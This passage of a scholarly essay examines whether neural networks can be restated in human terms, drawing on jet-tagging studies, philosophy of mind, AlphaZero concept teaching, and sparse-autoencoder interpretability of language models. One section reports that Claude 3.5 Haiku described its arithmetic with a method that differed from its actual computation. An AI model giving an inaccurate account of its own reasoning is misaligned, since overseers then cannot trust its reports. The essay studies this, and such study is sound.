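n is the number of particles, in hundreds, S measures the variety of particle types, and r describes how the energy spreads outwards. C combines the energies of pairs of particles with the angles between them, and D is large when a few particles carry most of the momentum. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A high score means a quark jet. The term 0.56/n grows as the number of particles falls, so jets with few particles tend to be classified as quark jets, as theory predicts.

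The formula scored 0.874, the same as the network it imitated. That network received only the same seven observables, so the match shows that a one-line formula can replace a network *once people have chosen the inputs*. ParticleNet-Lite still scores 0.028 higher, so the result does not show that the formula can replace it.

Part of that gap comes from the formula and part from the inputs. The formula matched a network that Vent and colleagues trained on unscaled inputs, but they also report a score of 0.884 for another network with the same seven observables. Compared with that better network, compressing the decision into a formula lowers the score by about 0.010, and the information missing from the seven observables accounts for about another 0.018. In practice, if a physicist sets the threshold to keep 30% of quark jets, the formula lets through one gluon jet in 68, while a classifier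 using ParticleNet-Lite's five main directions lets through one in 93.

Vent and colleagues did not test the full ParticleNet, so they did not measure its residual gap. The full version has two processing blocks where ParticleNet-Lite has one, and it summarises each jet in 256 numbers. If it scores at least as well as the small version, as one would expect, its gap is at least 0.028.

Most of the measured gap disappeared when the researchers changed the simulator. They had trained the taggers on jets from Pythia, a program that simulates collisions. When they tested them on jets from Herwig, which models particle formation differently, ParticleNet-Lite's score fell to 0.804 and the formula's to 0.801. Much of the network's advantage may therefore have come from details of Pythia that Herwig does not share. If so, a restatement without those details may lose little that is true of real jets.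 But the researchers compared only two simulators and did not test on real collisions.

### Inside a transformer

The restatements above reproduce a network's results without describing its computation. Rai and Ganguly (2026) examined the computation itself in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small Particle Transformer, the type of tagger that now dominates the field, to recognise top quarks. Its main components are attention heads, which determine how information about one particle affects the network's description of another. The network had 16 heads and about 1.3 million parameters, and it scored 0.9793, compared with about 0.985 for the full-size design.

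The researchers switched off the heads one by one to see which mattered most, then kept only the top six, which had an AUC of 0.9527. They describe this as 97.3% of the full model's AUC, which is generous because guessing already scores 0.5. The full model puts about 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, and the six heads about 4.7%, more than twice as many. The six heads are also not unique, since eight of 200 random sets of six did at least as well.

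Rai and Ganguly copied heads' outputs from one run of the network into another and examined which pairs of particles each head attends to, in order to find out what each head does. They concluded that one head in the first layer summarises faint and narrow-angle radiation, that heads in the second layer use that summary to pick out pairs of particles with a large combined mass, and that a head in the last layer gathers the results.

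They also checked which observables a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce, as measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. Jet mass reached 0.97. Among the energy observables that target two-prong or three-prong structure, the best two-prong measure reached 0.945 and the best three-prong measure only 0.804, even though a top quark decays into three quarks. The top quark first decays into a W boson and one quark, and the W then decays into the other two. Rai and Ganguly infer that the network mainly detects the W inside the jet.

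A physicist can understand this restatement, but the evidence for it is indirect. A good match shows that a quantity is available inside the network, even if the final decision does not depend on it. Some of the heads also attended more closely to three-particle patterns than to two-particle ones. Rai and Ganguly reconcile the findings by proposing that the heads use three-particle patterns to determine where they attend, and then pass on mostly two-prong information.

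Tools for interpreting networks can give misleading results. One common method applies a network's final decision step to its earlier layers, to see how much of the answer the network has computed by then. At the last layer before the network combines its information about the particles, this method gave an AUC of 0.111, far worse than guessing. When the researchers trained a new decision step for the same layer, the AUC rose to 0.977. The layer already contained the information, but in a form that the original decision step could not use.

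Rai and Ganguly did not build a tagger from their findings, so their study does not measure what gap remains between the transformer and human observables. They also warn that larger models may contain richer circuits. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether people can trace the decisions of a tagger with millions of parameters to the structure of the jet.

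### Has the gap grown?

Schwartz predicts that the residual gap will widen as networks improve. The measurements seem at first to support his prediction, since the gap is larger for the newer network.

| Jets | Network and its AUC | Restatement and its AUC | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| W or ordinary | Convolutional, 0.9531 | Six observables, 0.9504 | 0.0027 |
| W or ordinary | Convolutional, 0.9531 | Seven observables, 0.9528 | 0.0003 |
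| Quark or gluon, Pythia | ParticleNet-Lite, 0.902 | One-line formula, 0.874 | 0.028 |
| Quark or gluon, Herwig | ParticleNet-Lite, 0.804 | One-line formula, 0.801 | 0.003 |

But the W and quark-gluon studies involved different tasks and different kinds of restatement. The W study used a small network to combine the observables, whereas the quark-gluon study used only a formula. The kind of jet also matters. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) generated artificial jets from models whose probabilities they could compute, so they could calculate the best score any tagger could achieve on those jets. Existing taggers came much closer to that limit for W jets than for top jets.

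The limit on tagging accuracy also counts against Schwartz's forecast. Some jets of different origins look the same, so no tagger can tell them apart, however large it is. On a fixed task, the residual gap between the network and its restatement can therefore grow only until the network reaches that limit, after which only the restatement can improve.

A fairer test compares taggers on the same jets. *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues, 2019) compared many taggers on the standard collection of simulated top jets, from which Rai and Ganguly drew theirs. A network fed with observables that measure how well a jet fits different numbers of prongs scored 0.981, and so did a convolutional network. ParticleNet scored 0.985, and the later, full-size Particle Transformer scored about the same when trained on this collection alone. Training it first on 100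 million other simulated jets raised its score to about 0.988. The other networks' lead over the one fed with observables has thus grown from roughly zero to 0.007.

This is the direction Schwartz predicted, and the rise from 0.981 to 0.988 removes more than a third of the wrongly ordered pairs. However, the comparison uses the observables from 2019, so the networks improved while the human-readable observables stayed the same. The W study shows what can happen when physicists use a better network to look for a better observable.

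Small differences in AUC can matter a great deal in a real search. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z'→tt̄ Search*, Kumari and Sarkar (2026) trained seven taggers on a fast simulation and applied them to a more detailed one without retraining. Taggers with similar AUCs differed by up to a factor of three in how clearly they would reveal a new particle. The transformers kept their lead in the detailed simulation, and it grew with the particle's mass. This qualifies the quark-gluon result, because here the change of simulation did not erase the complex models' advantage.

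But this is a weak test of the residual gap. The readable model was a large set of decision trees using 19 observables, which did not include the jet's mass or a standard measure of three-prong structure. The transformers received information about particle types and tracks that some of the other networks lacked. Their lead therefore reflects both better processing and better information. Kumari and Sarkar say that a fuller set of observables could improve the trees.

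### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin, who wants developers to build intrinsically interpretable models in place of black boxes, denies that readability has to cost accuracy. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) relies on what statisticians call the Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a chosen family of models F and a small margin ε, the set contains every model that does almost as well as the best one:

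R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

Rudin argues that if many different models can perform almost equally well on the data, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, because even a large set of models could all be complicated.

Whether a readable model is "as accurate" as other models depends on what inputs the others can use, and the quark-gluon study contains a small example. When Vent and colleagues repeated the symbolic regression at the same length, it produced quite different formulas that all scored 0.874. With a margin of 0.001, these formulas belong to the Rashomon set for models that use the same unscaled observables, judging by that study's results. But they fall well short of the set for models that use the whole jet, where ParticleNet-Lite scores 0.902.

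Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, in which each column already means something to a person. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues found that three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in Florida records about as well as COMPAS did. One plausible reason is that re-arrest depends on many things that no record contains, so a complex model can't predict it much better than a simple one.

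Later tests on tables have had mixed results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven additive models, which add up a separate readable effect for each factor, with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) showed that a pre-trained transformer could beat well-tuned tree-based models on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Most of those tree-based models were also hard to read, so this did not directly test Rudin's claim, but it does show that standard models had not reached the highest possible accuracy on many tables.

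The argument is harder to apply to images and language, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing on its own. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that identify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. These classifiers came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, but a network still computes the resemblance, so a user can see which parts matched without knowing why the network scored them as similar. For language, nobody has found a short, readable program that can do what a large language model does.

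Jets are an intermediate case between tables and photographs. Their raw data mean as little to the eye as pixels do, but physicists can use theory to decide which combinations are worth computing. They can also build the theory into a tagger from the start. Schwartz himself helped design such a model, JUNIPR, which treats a jet as a series of splittings. In the tagging version, Rai and Ganguly explain, each splitting contributes separately to the decision, and its contribution has a direct physical meaning. The radiologists in the X-ray study had no comparable theory of how race might appear in an image, and the traits they thought of accounted for little of the network's performance.

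Even where Rudin is right, a readable model of equal accuracy may not explain the black box it replaces. A court that adopts the three rules doesn't need to know how COMPAS works. But a physicist who wants to learn what the convolutional network found in W jets may not learn it from the seven observables, which match the network's score but order nearly 3% of the pairs differently.

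## Whether some machine concepts lie beyond human understanding

In the quark-gluon study, one of the five directions behind ParticleNet-Lite's performance matched no single observable that the physicists tried. A wider search might turn up the missing quantity. The quantity might instead have an accurate description that is too long for anyone to absorb in a lifetime, or it might be a concept that no human mind could form, however much time and help it had. Only the last possibility would put the concept permanently out of reach, and failed attempts alone can't establish it, because people would fail to understand the network in all three cases.

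### The argument from other minds

A cat cannot learn calculus, no matter how patiently someone teaches it, because its brain does not support the kind of thought calculus requires. Human brains also evolved, so they presumably have limits too, and a sufficiently capable machine might use concepts beyond those limits. Schwartz similarly likens people facing a theory of everything to cats facing chess.

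Philosophers had been making related arguments for decades. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. On a common reading, his point is that words get their meaning from the activities and concerns of those who use them, and we share too few of these with lions. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that a person could know how a bat's sonar works and still not know what it is like to be the bat.

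These examples don't apply to machine concepts. Zoologists can explain why lions hunt in groups, and engineers can explain sonar. Explaining a network likewise means knowing which features of the input matter and how the network combines them. It doesn't require knowing what it is like to be the network, if it is like anything. But Nagel's essay also makes a broader claim that does apply to machines. He thought there might be facts that people could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because our structure doesn't allow us the right type of concepts.

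Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn developed this idea. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its own structure limits what it can come to believe. McGinn used the term "cognitive closure" in a 1989 article on consciousness. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and people may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. Closure is a fact about the mind, so the property itself may be ordinary. McGinn thought that people are cognitively closed to the link between brain and consciousness. In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), he complains that the name "mysterianism" suggests a fondness for spooky mysteries, which neither he nor the linguist Noam Chomsky intended.

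McGinn points out that claims of closure vary in strength. One can be certain that something is a permanent mystery, think it probable, or hold only that it might be one for all anybody knows. He thinks people can be certain in some cases, but his example is the exact temperature of a particular volume, where people already have the concept and lack only the measurement. Schwartz makes only the weakest kind of claim, so the cat analogy has to make closure likely if it is to support his conclusion.

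The strength of the cat analogy depends on what separates cats from people. Cats lack language as well as calculus, so they cannot ask what they are missing, write down an intermediate result or learn from a cat that died a century ago. Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) offers a better comparison, a world in which everybody has a permanent mental age of nine. These people would have language and could ask questions, but they could not grasp much of what is true in physics and mathematics. Other beings might likewise understand things that we cannot. This comparison is more convincing because it shows that having a language is not enough to understand everything. But it still assumes that minds above ours would differ from us in the way that we differ from the nine-year-olds, and critics of cognitive closure deny that.

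### Three replies

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what could justify treating a creature's noises as language if nobody could translate any of them. To treat them as speech, an interpreter has to connect them with what the creature believes and wants, and that is already the start of a translation. Davidson also considered languages that only partly resist translation. He argued that an interpreter has to assume broad agreement before identifying any disagreement, which leaves no clear line between having different concepts and having different opinions.

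His argument applies well to a common method of studying networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work for saying that a pattern of activity inside a network represents some property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and researchers must be able to make the network represent the property incorrectly by altering the pattern. Researchers have to name the property before they can apply these conditions. They can therefore use the conditions to confirm that a network has a concept people already have, but the conditions alone don't let them discover one that people lack.

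But behavior other than speech can also be evidence that a system has concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so something in it must respond to features of a position that matter, whether or not anyone can say which. A network could also share most of its concepts with people and have a few that nobody can translate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* provides evidence of a large overlap. It reports that many human chess concepts could be read off the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Davidson's argument therefore counts against the possibility of a machine whose concepts are all alien, but has much less force against one with only a few alien concepts.

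The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that some concepts are closed to human minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he notes that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He argues that people are universal in a similar way: they can understand anything that can be understood, and tools can make up for their limited speed and memory. On this view, no threshold separates people from machines the way one separates cats from people.

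The comparison with computers does not establish that people are universal *explainers*, as Deutsch needs them to be. A person with unlimited paper and time could carry out every multiplication in PaLM, and could in that sense run any network. But they could do so without understanding the steps, as Weinberg's glass of water showed, and no theorem about explanation matches the ones about computation. Deutsch also allows people as much time and memory as they need. Even if he is right, an explanation might take a person ten thousand years to grasp, which would make it useless to a hospital.

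In *The End of Science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis object that arguments for closure usually consider an unaided brain, whereas scientists work with notation, instruments, computers and one another. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most who went to school can do it on paper. No single engineer knows how to make every part of an airliner, but companies still build airliners. Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine such aids in endlessly many ways, so anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should show that no combination would help. They also distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively. For example, physicists calculate extremely precisely with quantum mechanics, though many say they cannot picture what it describes.

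This reply accounts for how people have overcome limits that once looked fixed, which the cat analogy does not, but it gives less reason to think they always will. Nobody could check every possible combination of aids, so the failure to rule them all out is weak evidence that one of them would work. Division of labour can also produce a result that no member of the group understands. A black-box instrument may extend what the group can predict without helping anyone understand how the instrument works.

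### A formal statement

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the disagreement more exactly. Let C_M be the set of concepts that a machine can understand and C_H the set that a person can understand. If every member of C_M is also in C_H, a person can immediately understand all the concepts the machine uses. The remainder, written C_M \ C_H, contains concepts that the machine has and the person does not. Many of these may be learnable with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. The alien concepts, C_A, are those that cannot be effectively translated:

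C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

On present evidence, the unmatched direction in the quark-gluon tagger may represent a concept that the model uses and humans don't yet have. Nobody knows whether humans could learn it, because physicists have barely begun trying to express it in terms people understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general intelligences based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They think mechanistic interpretability requires some version of this to be true, since researchers cannot explain a model if most of what drives it is incomprehensible to them. On the strong version, which they call the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence. On the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory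 complexity class", an idea modelled on Deutsch's universality. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class, and they acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the conjecture.

According to the strong principle, humans could grasp any concept given "sufficient time", concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. This could be true even if some concepts would take more than a lifetime to grasp. The principle therefore doesn't guarantee that a doctor or a judge could understand a concept in time to use it.

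The weak principle has a different problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could refer to the share of variation in a model's behaviour that people can explain. If human concepts accounted for 99% of the variation in a diagnostic network's outputs, the weak principle would count this as success even if the remaining 1% contained every fatal mistake. Someone looking for faults needs to know which behaviour the explanation leaves out, and cannot learn this from a high percentage.

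The performance gap between a network and a restatement of it in human terms partly tests whether the network's skill requires alien concepts. If the restatement performs as well as the network on every kind of case, the skill doesn't require any alien concepts the network contains. A remaining gap doesn't prove that the skill requires them, because people may have chosen the wrong observables.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

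In the most direct test, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the players as current and former world champions. Chess suits this test because centuries of recorded games give a good sample of what people know about it, and because AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself.

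AlphaZero combines a search with a network that estimates, for a given position, which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. Each layer of the network turns the position into a list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in that position.

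To find v without deciding beforehand what the concept was, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones that its search had rated worse. If a concept motivates a plan, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here zₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and zₜ⁻ from a worse one. For a plan to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many lists can meet these conditions, so the researchers favoured ones with mostly zero entries, to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

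They then filtered the candidates for usefulness and novelty. To test usefulness, they showed example positions to a second AI system that had not learned the concept, and checked that it improved more than it did with random positions. To test novelty, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In two of the later layers, the network's internal values varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games. They kept concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games.

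One surviving concept involves a position where White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

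The experiment with the grandmasters had three phases. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in examples of each concept, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A player scored by finding the moves that AlphaZero preferred. Schut and colleagues report the following scores:

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
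|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 47%. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But the percentages are consistent with tests of only 12 puzzles each for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved only one more puzzle the second time. Even if teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

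The study also doesn't describe a control group of players; the random positions were a control only for the AI student. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they got used to the format, or because they noticed that the natural-looking move was usually wrong. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated *other* concepts. If that group improved as much, the grandmasters would have learned a general habit of looking for surprising moves rather than the particular concepts. The 2025 version says, with suitable caution, that the results "suggest" an improvement.

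Even if the teaching worked, the way the researchers chose the concepts limits what the experiment can show about closure. They kept only concepts that an AI student could learn, and they recruited some of the people most likely to learn them. The filter would probably have removed any concept that no human could grasp before it reached the players. The experiment therefore supports the claim that C_M \ C_H contains concepts people can learn, but it doesn't estimate how many others they can't.

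The concepts may not have been very foreign to begin with. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional human principles. In the queen example, every grandmaster already knew how to regroup pieces but had to learn that regrouping can be right even when an attack looks obvious. The novelty test cannot distinguish a new idea from a new use of an old one, because it checks only whether information is absent from human games, which doesn't show whether the idea is absent from human minds.

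The players also learned from examples rather than a definition. The researchers could describe the queen concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that such labels oversimplify. Teaching the players this way resembles Krenn and colleagues' criterion that an understanding should be teachable, but a grandmaster who can find the right move may still be unable to explain why it is right.

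### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts that existing words describe badly. Chess players talk about "forks" and "pins" because describing each one from scratch would make conversation impractical, and Hewitt and colleagues think people will need similar words for what AlphaZero does. A useful word has to have the right level of detail. A record of the network's exact computation is too specific to apply to another position, while saying that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too vague to predict much.

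New words could also keep people from reading human concepts into a machine. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", where the M stands for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Assuming that a machine's concept is the same as the nearest human one is a real anthropocentric bias, but the remedy is a more careful explanation, so the bias is no reason to stop asking for one.

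The title of Hewitt and colleagues' article is stronger than its argument. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, if the description can be long and cumbersome. They favor new words because a short name is easier to use and to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A short name could let a student learn in a term a concept that nobody could otherwise grasp in a lifetime. It cannot help with a concept that no human could form, because a person can use a name for something without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues accept this limit, and say that new words work best for concepts just outside a learner's present reach. They describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" only for concepts that humans cannot learn.

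Their demonstration adds new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers trained the lists for their new words while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both convey human concepts to the model. A third word stands for the model's own concept of a good answer, and the researchers used it to study which answers the model favours. Only this word conveys a concept from the model to people, which is the direction relevant to whether some machine concepts lie beyond human understanding, and the concept of a good answer is not one that people struggle to conceive.

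Hewitt and colleagues doubt that machines will come to share our concepts as they improve and so make new words unnecessary. They argue that progress narrowed the gap only while machines were approaching human ability, and that superhuman machines will probably widen it. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, in ways nobody has learned to reason about. This second point is good evidence that models do not yet process language as people do. The argument about superhuman ability is weaker, because people can understand how a machine does a task even when it does the task better than they do. Grandmasters, for example, can follow many of AlphaZero's plans even though it beats all of them.

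### Is it mysticism to call networks incomprehensible?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to the idea that networks are mysterious. They argue that even if the human mind cannot be understood, it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of machines that people designed and built. Engineers know a network's structure, its purpose, and the mathematical function they asked it to approximate. They often cannot predict or control what it will do, but that is also true of pendulums and databases, which people don't call incomprehensible. Guest and colleagues think talk of mystery relies on a loose sense of "understanding" and helps companies sell AI.

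This view is close to that of Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that networks are already explainable, and it faces a similar difficulty. The computer scientist who blogs as kripken replies with three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the task a system performs, the method it uses, and the hardware or code that carries out the method. Guest and colleagues are right that people know a network's task and its arithmetic, but people often don't know its method. Someone trying to beat a chess program gains little from knowing that it plays chess, or from having the computer on the table, but a great deal from knowing that it looks only three moves ahead, because they can then prepare a threat that takes four.

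kripken also answers an argument from the body of the preprint. A single unit in a network does roughly the same calculation as logistic regression, the method FICO uses for credit scores. Guest and colleagues ask why people who understand one unit should not also understand thousands. The reply is that many units together can do things that one cannot. Logistic regression cannot even pick out the legal moves in a chess position, whereas networks play at expert level. In principle, a large enough network can carry out any algorithm, so knowing the parts leaves a huge number of possible methods open. This doesn't show that any particular network uses a sophisticated method, as kripken acknowledges, and finding out which method it does use is the work that remains.

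The AlphaZero study illustrates how people can know a program's mechanism and still miss a concept it uses. DeepMind had built the program and could access every weight, but its researchers still had to run a search to find the queen manoeuvre, and world champions apparently learned something from the result. Guest and colleagues, who according to kripken accept that people do not understand the *data* a network stores, could reply that the champions learned a fact about chess and nothing about networks. But the concept also describes how AlphaZero chooses its moves, and nobody could have found it by knowing only what the program was for and how each unit worked.

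The complaint has more force against the claim of closure. It is much easier to say that no human could understand a network than to show it, and a company may find the claim convenient when asked why its product made a mistake. Although kripken criticises Guest and colleagues, he agrees with them here, and sees no reason to think that the unknown methods are unsolvable. They disagree about whether anything important remains to be found out, and neither side's argument depends on there being a concept that people could never grasp.

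## How much of a language model's reasoning people can read

People can know a network's task and the arithmetic it performs without knowing its method, as kripken's chess example showed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic worked out much of the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, uses to add 36 and 59.

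To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", which gives a number near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation again with this question included and found the same two paths behind the 95. They suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to describe adding through another, by imitating explanations in its training text, so its description need not match its computation.

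The researchers could read the model's computation, but the model's own explanation, though plausible, did not match it. The model's method differs from the one children learn, but a child could follow it.

The evidence for the two paths goes beyond a single sum. The researchers recorded how the model's internal parts responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found that the part that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active in texts that contain no sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 part with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if that part supplies the last digit.

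### Splitting activity into features

Finding these parts took special tools, because a language model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, often seem to have several unrelated functions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so it takes a pair of neurons to identify a concept.

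A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the concepts, which researchers call features. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one point. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, in which each entry gives the strength of one feature, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following sum as small as possible:

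‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active on any given text. Raising λ makes the description shorter but less accurate. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with *it*".

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many readable features from a single-layer language model. Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related tool, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The tool trains features to imitate what the neurons compute, to build a "replacement model" whose steps researchers can trace. Claude's replacement had 30 million features. Where it failed to match the original, the researchers added a correction that nobody can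 interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them.

Lindsey and colleagues were studying a substitute, so they tested their conclusions on the real model. In one case, they told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, were active, although the question did not use the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder problems, its second hypothesis. A doctor would recognise this reasoning and could argue with it.

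Other medical cases were less clear. Claude sensibly proposed asking a man with swollen ankles and breathlessness about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether it had weighed one diagnosis against another. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it works, they say, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

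### What the restatement loses

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) measures more exactly what features leave out. The OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. When they replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the version rebuilt from the features and let the rest of the model run as usual, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

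This residual gap is large, and it resembles the ones physicists measured for jet taggers. It probably understates the loss from restating the whole model, because the researchers replaced only one layer. But some of the loss may come from flaws in the autoencoder, so the gap doesn't show that a tenth, or any other share, of GPT-4's concepts are untranslatable. The restatement also isn't really readable as a whole, since reading 16 million labels at ten seconds each would take five years of nonstop reading.

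Confidence in features faded soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Features also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition, the theory behind features, remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes and autoencoders can find readable features even without superposition.

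OpenAI has also tried building a more readable model from the start. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The researchers found that a handful of parts did this. Some detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention head then copied its type to the end of the text. For tasks like this, the set of parts involved was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

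The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal capability, and the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of PaLM's size. A larger sparse model can be both more capable and more readable than a smaller one, so the trade-off between capability and readability is not fixed. But no company would build its main product this way while it takes so much more computing power.

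### Are the neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to features because they thought neurons were unreadable, and in 2026 several groups challenged that assumption. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If so, researchers can trace a computation through the model itself and avoid the errors that a substitute model introduces.

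In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, challenged the older view, which he had helped to establish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he re-examines a famous image-classifier neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He and his colleagues had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

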